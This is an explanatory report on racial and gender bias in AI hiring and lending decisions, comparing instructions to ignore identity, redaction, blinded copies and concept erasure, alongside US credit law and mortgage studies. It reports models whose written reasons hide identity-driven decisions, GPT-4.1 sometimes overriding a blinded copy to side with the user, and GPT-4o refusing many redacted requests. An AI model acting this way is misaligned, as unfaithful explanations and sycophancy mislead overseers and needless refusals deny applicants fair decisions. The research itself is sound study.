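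Auditors who only count changed decisions can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real bias as noise. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applications with men's names. Changing the names to women's changes 60 decisions, 45 from acceptance to rejection and 15 the other way. Rewording a sentence changes 55 decisions, 28 in one direction and 27 in the other. The totals are similar, but the name change leaves women with 30 fewer acceptances, a clearly significant difference (McNemar's statistic is about 14), while the rewording has almost no net effect.

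The same reasoning supports Gao and colleagues' findings, although they did not use a neutral-edit control. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Random reactions to different spellings would have split these pairs about evenly, especially since the names came from long lists. The control results give more reason to doubt that race explains the 15 per cent of decisions that changed for Llama-3.1-8B, since many of them may have changed for other reasons.

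A neutral edit cannot correct for everything. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" and asked models whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative. The models wrongly called sentences negative more often when the label was "white" than on average across six groups.

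The researchers suspect that this reflects how people write rather than hostility to white people. American texts often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white, so a phrase such as "white cartoonist" is unusual and may appear mostly in texts about conflict. Rewording the rest of the sentence would not reveal this problem, because the unusual label would remain.

This could have affected Tamkin and colleagues' results, since they compared every group with a person the prompt explicitly called white. If that label lowered the score, other groups would have seemed to be favoured. The gaps were smaller when names conveyed race, which fits this explanation, but that could also be because a name is a weaker signal than a label. Testing several kinds of cue, such as names, pronouns and club memberships, is the best way to avoid mistaking a quirk of one cue for a reaction to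 the group.

Adding an instruction to ignore gender also changes the prompt, so it needs its own control. An employer could run its applications with the original prompt, with the instruction added, and with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length added instead. Suppose women's versions average 66 and men's 72 with the original prompt, 67 and 71 with the irrelevant sentence, and 69 and 70 with the instruction. The instruction seems to cut the gap by 5 points, from 6 to 1, but 2 of those points would have disappeared with the irrelevant sentence too.

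## Experiments that compare instruction with removal

Testing only the instruction cannot show whether removing the information would have worked better. To find out, researchers have to apply both strategies to the same files, ideally with a blinded baseline as well.

### Ignoring a name and deleting it

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tried both strategies on job applications in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted 60 anonymised American résumés, half from finance and half from health care, into the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under twelve women's and twelve men's names, all with the surname Sato. The jobs were finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

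The plain prompt included the candidate's name without any instructions about it. A second version told the model to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. In the third version, software replaced the name with a placeholder before the model received the file.

With the plain prompt, women's versions scored 0.162 points higher than men's. The instruction reduced this gap by a statistically insignificant 0.023 points. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction probably removed no more than about two-fifths of the gap and may have removed none. For Llama 3.3, the model with the smallest bias, the gap was slightly larger with the instruction.

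Deleting the name removed 0.135 points of the 0.139-point gap and did not otherwise raise or lower scores. The starting gap is smaller here because it excludes GPT-4o.

However, redaction was bound to succeed in this experiment because removing the names made the paired files identical. The models still gave these identical files different scores in 17 per cent of pairs, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that makes answers most repeatable.

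The experiment therefore shows that the models inferred gender from the name, but it cannot show how well redaction works when other cues remain, such as the languages and hobbies that let models infer identity in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of requests when the placeholder labelled the candidate a private person, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of the comparison. They attribute the refusals to its safety filter. A plainer label, such as "Candidate 12", might avoid them, but the experiment did not test one. An employer whose software treats a missing score as a rejection would turn people away because of redaction, which is meant to protect them.

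The researchers tried only one instruction, so a different wording might have done better.

### Distance from the blinded decision

Christian and Mazor measured the distance from the blinded baseline as well as the bias between groups. They started from Tamkin and colleagues' 70 yes-or-no questions, for which a language model had written a separate text for each combination of race, gender and age. They found that 91 per cent of the sets of five prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other ways. In one scenario about 60-year-old military recruits, the white woman was described as "elderly" and the Black woman as "young". Part of the bias that Tamkin and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the wording.

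Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios, including two in which "yes" was the worse outcome for the person, and rebuilt the other 65 from templates. Each scenario had nine versions. Eight covered every combination of two genders and four races, and the ninth, the blinded baseline, left out race and used "they". Christian and Mazor ran the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and on GPT-4.1.

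For each prompt they calculated the log-odds of "yes", the scale that Tamkin and colleagues had used. The error for a file is the distance between its log-odds and those of the blinded version, ignoring the sign:

error = |log-odds with identity − log-odds without identity|

The table gives the average error.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
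| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the case without race and gender, then decide | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the decisions further from the blinded baseline. An error of 1.34 in the favourable direction would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 79 per cent, and an error of 2.49 would raise it to 92 per cent. The instruction to decide as if you didn't know, which describes the blinded baseline most literally, did worst with both models.

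At the same time, average bias between groups fell in some cases. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and Qwen favoured women slightly more when told to ignore gender, but other differences shrank. Both models became more lenient overall when told to ignore race and gender, answering "yes" more often, which helps to explain this combination.

The instructions also over-corrected in some cases. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. In the same scenario, Qwen favoured women by 0.22 without an instruction and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

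These errors measure changes in confidence, and many of them would not reverse a decision. If GPT-4.1 is 99.9 per cent likely to approve a blinded file, an error of 3.85 in the unfavourable direction still leaves it about 95 per cent likely to approve. Some of the extra error may come from the added words, which the researchers could have checked by adding the same instruction to the blinded files. The models had to answer immediately with a single word, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons first.

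The last row of the table shows the results of a test in which the user asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, and the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then told the model to consider only the new text. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the errors were still two to three times as large as with no instruction. A redacted copy therefore did not produce a blinded decision while the original was still in the conversation. Jurors and judges have similar trouble disregarding information they have heard.

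### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returned its answer. The copy received only the information that the first model included in the prompt.

The models rarely used the tool without being told to. They used it most when told to ignore race and gender or to decide as if they didn't know either. They often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

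| Instruction | Qwen: cases in which it consulted the copy | Qwen: requests with gendered pronouns | GPT-4.1: cases in which it consulted the copy | GPT-4.1: requests with gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 78% | 24% | 33% |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 8% | 65% | 35% | 18% |

When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 sent its copy a request without gendered pronouns in only about 16 per cent of cases (24 per cent × 67 per cent), and Qwen did so in about 7 per cent. The models almost never consulted the copy when told only not to discriminate. Some requests also left out the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

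Christian and Mazor then supplied correctly redacted requests themselves and gave the models the blinded copy's answers. Both models mostly followed those answers. With each of the three instructions, they made fewer errors than with no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. No other method in the study came as close to the blinded baseline. However, the models did not reliably produce good redactions on their own.

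The first model can also reject its copy's answer. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy's answer 83 per cent of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor infer that the model sometimes knowingly sided with the user. A hiring model could override its copy just as selectively, although the experiment on race and gender found no significant bias of this kind.

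An employer can avoid the risk by having ordinary software redact every application, send it to a fresh copy of the model and treat the copy's answer as final. Consulting the copy from within a conversation is more useful when the first model needs the full file for another purpose, such as writing to the applicant. This requires at least one extra request and adds some delay, but it lets an auditor read exactly what the copy received and check whether the first model followed its answer.

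### Instructions in realistic prompts

Tamkin and colleagues found that a well-worded instruction removed most of the bias in short, general scenarios. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held for prompts closer to those an employer would write. They took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models decided whether to interview each candidate.

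Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, most of the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also said that only about the top 10 per cent of candidates should get an interview.

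Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Asking for a short written explanation before the decision made the racial gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also demanded a highly selective choice. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

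Meta's page contained language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. When the researchers deleted that language, the gaps stayed about the same size. They offer no firm explanation of why company details have this effect.

No wording was reliably best. With Mistral Small, the racial gap was 4 points under an instruction that explicitly ruled out discrimination in either direction and 15 points under one about checking for hidden assumptions. With Gemini, the gaps were 11 and 5 points, respectively. All the prompts contained an instruction, so the study did not measure how large the gaps would have been without one. It does show that a model can have a large bias in a realistic test even with an instruction that seems to work in a simple one. Even the realistic prompts lacked a detailed job description, so results could differ again with an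 employer's own prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue to race that remained after names were removed, which the Japanese experiment could not do. They removed names from the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The gaps with names had been 11.6 and 10.3 points, so with only that line as a cue, the bias was still roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as large. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but they are of broadly similar standing and the two pairs come from the same cities.

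### Bias that the written reasons leave out

Employers may not be able to catch this kind of bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from the biased tests for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and another model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out longer reasoning before it answers. In one test, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found no mention of race or gender there either.

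In one case the model read the same military technician's résumé under two names. It recommended Tamika Williams for an interview because her experience and engineering degree outweighed some flaws in how the résumé was presented. It rejected Todd Baker, citing an outdated résumé format and a background outside the technology industry. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only one of them.

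In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) repeated the hiring test on the same résumés with seven models. They used an automated search for influences missing from the models' stated reasons. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The smaller gaps fit the earlier finding that written reasoning reduces bias. The method also discards borderline results, so the true gaps may be larger.

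The search found similar biases in invented loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence described the applicant as a member of a minority religion instead of the majority one. It cited religion in only 12 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

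Some models do mention identity, however. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related cue in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Neither calling the background irrelevant nor leaving it out proves that it had no effect. Only a paired test can check either kind of explanation.

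### Concept erasure step by step

Karvonen and Marks then tried removing race and gender from inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Concept erasure alters these numbers so that they no longer carry information about a given attribute. It relies on the finding that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. If files about women tend to lie further along some direction than files about men, moving every file to the same position along it should prevent the rest of the model from using that difference.

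The version that Karvonen and Marks used is called affine concept editing. It has four steps, which they carried out separately for each layer.

First, they ran the model on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and averaged the activations for each group, giving r₁ for women and r₂ for men.

Second, they found the direction that separates the groups. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by s, its usual spread across files, so that naturally variable numbers would not dominate. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) They then scaled the result to a length of 1:

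d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ s

u = d ÷ |d|

Third, they calculated how far along u each average lies and took the midpoint as the neutral value:

b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) ÷ 2

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

Fourth, whenever the model read a new text, they moved each activation v to the neutral value:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

To hide race as well, they subtracted a second correction of the same kind along the direction for race.

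Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (8, 6) for women and (2, 2) for men, and the spreads are 2 and 1. The averages differ by (6, 4), and dividing by the spreads gives (3, 4). This has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the average for women is 8 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.6 and the average for men is 2.8, so the neutral value b is 6.2. Maria Keller's application has the activation (9, 5).

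| | Activation before | Position along u | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for women | (8, 6) | 9.6 | (5.96, 3.28) |
| Average for men | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (4.04, 4.72) |
| Maria Keller | (9, 5) | 9.4 | (7.08, 2.44) |

Maria Keller's application is 3.2 above the neutral value, so the edit subtracts 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56). All three rows now have a value of 6.2 along u. The edit doesn't change any differences between her application and the others in other directions.

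Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but it would move her activation to (3.36, −2.52), far from the activations the model normally produces. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, while moving activations to the midpoint kept them usable.

In the example, the edit also leaves some trace of gender. The two averages were 7.2 apart before the edit and are still 2.4 apart after it, because dividing by the spreads turned u slightly away from the straight line between them. Without that division the averages would coincide, but Karvonen and Marks kept it because it reduced the loss of general ability in the Gemma-3 models. A later part of the model could in principle use the remaining difference, so the test of the edit is whether the decisions still depend on identity.

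### What erasure achieved and what it cost

The table shows whether the models interviewed Black or white candidates more often, and by how many percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last two columns use Meta's details.

| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9, Black | 11.6, Black | 0.6, white |
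| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7, white | 10.3, Black | 0.2, Black |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5, Black | 3.8, Black | 0.5, Black |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5, Black | 2.1, Black | 0.5, white |

Erasure nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four models, and it worked similarly when the prompt included General Motors' details and a demand for selectivity. It also reduced the bias from college names to about 2 points or less on average, although the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios without colleges. This result is erasure's main advantage over deleting names, and it supports the view that the models were reacting to race and not to the colleges' prestige.

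Some results are exceptions to the averages. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after. With another instruction, its preference for candidates from Black colleges became a preference of 4.5 points for those from white colleges.

Karvonen and Marks measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B.

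The edit also changed how many people got interviews. The researchers attribute this mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral Small, whose interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 per cent while the rate for white candidates stayed at about 33 or 34 per cent. It does not fit Gemma-3 12B, which became more lenient towards both groups, with its interview rate rising from 48 to 67 per cent for white candidates and from 59 to 67 per cent for Black candidates. The study has no blinded baseline for these résumés, so it cannot show whether the edited decisions match those the models would have made without the names.

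### Whether an erased concept stays erased

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. Each application had four versions, with names suggesting different racial groups. Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when only the name changes. It is 0 if all four versions of an application get the same answer and 50 if two get "yes" and two get "no".

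Instructions failed badly in these models. When Gemma was told not to discriminate in hiring, its bias score rose from 8.55 to 20.34. Stronger wording brought the score to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone. LLaMA accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions. An employer who measured only the gap between groups would have counted rejecting everyone or accepting nearly everyone as a success.

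Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of the activations that carries race. They trained a program to find directions along which copying one applicant's values to another would change the decision as swapping their names would. For Gemma, copying the values produced the expected decision up to 85 per cent of the time. Replacing each applicant's values with the average across races cut Gemma's bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. Deleting the values reduced bias further for admissions, but made the model reject every job applicant.

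The directions found in one setting did not always work in another. Those from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but when the researchers put the same admissions details into a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41 to 4 per cent. When the application stated the person's race outright, the edit reduced the bias, but so did averaging all the activations in that layer, so the directions for race added little. LLaMA's results were weaker still. Averaging reduced its bias in admissions but not in hiring.

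Karvonen and Marks also derived their directions in a different setting, but got much better results than Nguyen and Tan. They used larger models and edited every layer at every word, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt. Either difference could explain the improvement, but neither study tested them separately. Arcuschin and colleagues later reproduced the bias on the same résumés but did not test the edit.

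More recent work has focused on stricter checks. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes tests for five models with up to 7 billion parameters that compare removing a bias direction with removing random directions of the same size. They also track how often each model still gives an answer and how well it performs on other tasks. An employer would need such checks to tell whether a model has become fairer or only less willing to decide.

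### Older models and invented cases

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind those now in use, and Gao and colleagues found that the size and direction of bias change between releases. A result for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 is therefore weak evidence of how a current model will respond to the same instruction.

The evidence for deleting a name depends less on the age of the model, because files that differ only in the name become identical once it is deleted, and no model can systematically score identical files differently. A stronger model may still infer more about gender from what is left. Erasure has to be redone for every new model, because the directions it removes are specific to one model's activations.

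The cases were also simpler than real ones. Christian and Mazor's scenarios are each a short paragraph, and Hoffstedde and colleagues' résumés describe American careers in Japanese. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés but attached invented identities to them. In a real application, the name, career history, hobbies and writing style all come from the same person, so several weak cues may indicate the same gender or race. Experiments that change one cue at a time may therefore underestimate how much information about gender or race remains after redaction.

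### Three forms of removal compared

An employer can redact the file before any model reads it, let a model that has seen the full file consult a blinded copy, or erase the attribute from the model's activations.

| | What the employer needs | Main costs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting the file | Control over the text sent to the model | Preparation, lost information and possible refusals | Residual cues |
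| Consulting a blinded copy | A way to start a separate conversation with the same model | Extra requests and delay | Residual cues, and the first model's freedom to overrule the copy |
| Concept erasure | An open-weight model and the skill to modify it | Technical work for each model, and some loss of ability | Traces outside the edited direction, and attributes nobody edited |

An employer who uses a commercial model such as Claude or GPT through the developer's service normally cannot edit its activations, and so can use only the first two methods. Erasure also requires example texts for each attribute. Karvonen and Marks edited only race (Black versus white) and gender (men versus women), so their edit would not necessarily reduce bias related to age, disability or other ethnic groups.

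Deleting the name and pronouns from Maria Keller's application would leave the mention of the women's rugby team. A blinded copy of the model would also see that line unless it was redacted. Erasure might remove what the line reveals about her gender while keeping the evidence that she captained a team.

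## Lending decisions made without the protected attribute

An employer can either delete an applicant's gender or tell its AI to ignore it, but US lenders have had much less choice since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Lenders therefore build their scoring models without race or sex, which makes consumer credit the longest-running large-scale case of redaction.

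### What US credit law requires

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. A lender may not consider race or sex in any part of a credit decision, and for most loans other than mortgages it may not ask about them. Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count an applicant's age against them if they are 62 or over.

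The Act bans lenders from using a protected attribute even when it would improve their predictions. For example, Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that if employers discriminate against women, a lender interested only in accuracy would use sex to predict an applicant's future income. When two groups with different risks pay the same price, the safer group partly subsidises the riskier one, so a rule against discrimination can work a little like affirmative action.

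Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The same rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which the Act allows for disadvantaged borrowers. The regulator had not rejected disparate-impact liability under the Act before in nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

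The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

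The dispute is about whether Congress wanted an effects test. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed attributes and doesn't mention effects, but the old regulation cited legislative history suggesting that Congress did want one. Since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so they could still allow private disparate-impact claims. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015.

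Without the effects test, the CFPB requires little more of a scoring model than omitting the protected attribute. A lender that chose an input because it stands in for race would still be discriminating intentionally. But if a model comes to rely on such an input through training, there may be no intent to prove.

### How much a mortgage file reveals

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs will prevent discrimination. She tested that belief on about 3,000 mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had added details of applicants' finances, jobs and properties to the usual records, which gave her about 40 variables per application. She simulated a lender that trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict the default risk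 of others.

Although the model did not use race, it gave minority applicants a higher median risk than white applicants. Removing the ten variables most correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap narrowed partly because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less between borrowers in general.

Gillis also tried to predict protected attributes from the other variables. Her model predicted whether a borrower was above or below the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84 (guessing would score 0.5), and whether a borrower was married with an AUC of 0.90. The ordinary variables in the file identified Black borrowers more accurately than their postal areas did. A lender that deletes postcodes because they are the best-known proxy may therefore leave stronger proxies in place.

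The effect of better data depends on why the protected attribute helps predict default. If race predicts default only because it stands in for wealth, a lender with better data on wealth has less use for race. If an attribute such as age directly affects future income, better data only make the attribute easier to infer from other variables. Gillis argues that a model without the attribute and a model with it could eventually make the same predictions.

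She also considers two stricter rules. One would exclude every proxy, including most of the inputs lenders have always used, such as income. The other would allow only inputs that a regulator or lender had approved in advance. In her simulation, a short list of traditional inputs predicted default less accurately than the full set. Such a list could also exclude people whom the traditional data do not cover. About 11 per cent of US adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3 per cent had too little history for a standard score. Records of other payments might help some of them borrow.

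Gillis simulated the defaults because the Boston data do not show who repaid. She first modelled which applications lenders had approved, using about 50 characteristics but not race, and then scaled the results to match real default rates. Race therefore has no separate effect on default in her simulation, so the gap between groups does not show a model inferring race and penalising it. If loan officers in 1990 penalised minority applicants, some of that penalty may have passed into the simulated defaults through correlated variables. The experiment shows how much information a redacted file can hold, but not much about how real lending models use it.

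### Who gains from a better model

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied real defaults by linking mortgage applications, which record race, to the later performance of 9.4 million US loans made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They then compared a traditional statistical model with a random forest, neither of which used race. They trained both on 70 per cent of the loans and tested them on the rest.

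A more flexible model can change the gap between racial groups in two ways. Fuster and colleagues call the first flexibility. Suppose default risk is high for people at both ends of some financial measure and low in the middle. A straight line misses this pattern, but a random forest captures it and predicts higher risk at both ends than the line did. If one group varies more on that measure, more of its members are at the ends and are now rated riskier, even though race has no effect on default.

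Alternatively, the financial measure may not itself affect default risk, but one group may default more often and be more common at both ends of the measure's range. The flexible model again predicts higher risk at both ends, but now because the measure helps it infer the group. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. The predictions look the same in both cases, so the researchers needed another way to tell the cases apart.

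They added race to the models and measured how much accuracy improved. Without race, the AUC for default was 0.8569 with the traditional model and 0.8634 with the random forest. Adding race raised these figures only to 0.8573 and 0.8641. Adding race and switching to the random forest together improved R², but most of that improvement came from the random forest's greater flexibility. Race accounted for 2 per cent of the improvement if they added it before switching models and 12 per cent if they added it afterwards.

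This calculation divides up the gain in accuracy rather than the gap between groups, and an attribute that adds little accuracy overall could still explain more of the difference between the groups it defines. The random forest predicted whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic with an R² of 0.081, against 0.062 for the traditional model. Under the rule that inputs reproduce a fixed group penalty in proportion to R², these inputs would reproduce only about 8 per cent of it. A lender with richer data on its customers could reproduce more.

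Fuster and colleagues then estimated what would happen if competing lenders set interest rates using each model. The spread in this table is the difference between a borrower's rate and the average rate at the time, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved, traditional model | Approved, random forest | Average spread, traditional model | Average spread, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
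| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The random forest approved more people in every group, and the approval gap between white non-Hispanic and Black borrowers narrowed slightly, from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The gap in interest rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 points, or from $210 to about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. Part of the wider rate gap may come from newly approved borrowers, who pay high rates. Rates also became more unequal within each group, most of all among Black borrowers.

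These results come from an economic model, not from prices that lenders charged. The data include only people who received a mortgage, so they cannot show how rejected applicants would have repaid. They also cannot show whether earlier discrimination caused the differences in income and credit history that both models use.

### Price gaps that default risk does not explain

A lender that charges one group more can usually argue that the group is riskier in ways researchers cannot see. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, avoids this problem by studying mortgages that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. These companies charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. Once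 the lender has paid the fee, it no longer bears the default risk, so that risk cannot justify charging different rates to two borrowers with the same score and ratio.

Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more than other borrowers with equivalent risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues put the extra cost at more than $450 million a year, including on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Online "fintech" lenders had gaps about as large as other lenders' on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, but smaller gaps on some FHA loans. Online applications prevent a loan officer from reacting to an applicant's face, but they evidently do not remove every difference in price.

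One possible reason is that lenders charge more where they expect borrowers not to shop around. An algorithm could predict this from a borrower's neighbourhood or behaviour without inferring race. The study cannot fully separate the effect of such pricing from the effects of borrowers missing cheaper offers or lenders reacting to race itself. Up-front fees also complicate the comparison, because borrowers can pay more at the start to get a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021) that differences in these fees offset the racial gaps in interest rates on FHA loans.

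### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions. Many commentators took the case as an example of an algorithm that discriminated through proxies for sex.

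New York's Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

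Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories. If a couple's mortgage and oldest cards are in the husband's name, a lender sees a long repayment record for him and a short one for her. Lenders assess each applicant separately, though many couples assumed that a shared income entitled them to equal limits. The card also did not allow joint accounts or additional users at first, so a wife with a low limit could not share her husband's.

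The investigation answered the legal question of whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. But comparing applicants with similar credit histories cannot show whether those histories understate how reliably married women repay. If they do, a lender can omit sex, pass the test and still offer many women less credit than their actual risk justifies. The complaints alone could not have settled either question, because a handful of couples is too small a sample to show a pattern across hundreds of thousands of decisions.

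### Language models as mortgage underwriters

All these lenders used statistical models with fixed inputs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues tested how language models make lending decisions when given the applicant's race. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races (Black and white) and three credit scores. The models recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

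The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than white applicants with identical finances. The gap was largest for weak applications. At a credit score of 640, the main model in the study, a version of GPT-4, approved about 95 per cent of white applicants and less than 80 per cent of Black applicants. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed such disparities.

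The researchers then added a one-sentence instruction to make the decisions without bias. It eliminated the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates, so the same instruction could be enough for one decision and too little for another in the same reply. Approval rates can also be equal without the decisions matching the blinded baseline, as Christian and Mazor showed with other models.

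The models in the mortgage experiment are several generations old, so its result is best treated as historical. More recent tests that included lending had mixed results. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences between names, while Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from a minority religion. The experiments used different cues and applications, so their results don't show a trend.

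For a US lender, telling a model to ignore race is a poor substitute for redacting it, even if the instruction works. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race, and a lender that had put it in the prompt would struggle to prove that the model had ignored it. The lender would also have to check the rest of the file, because a letter explaining a missed payment can reveal a religion or nationality that the fixed fields of a credit score never included.

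### Estimating race from names and addresses

Mortgage lenders can calculate their own approval rates by race because federal law requires them to record and report applicants' race and sex. This is one reason so much lending research concerns mortgages. A credit card company that has never recorded race cannot calculate these rates from its own records. The parties in the Workday case have the same problem with age, which their data do not include.

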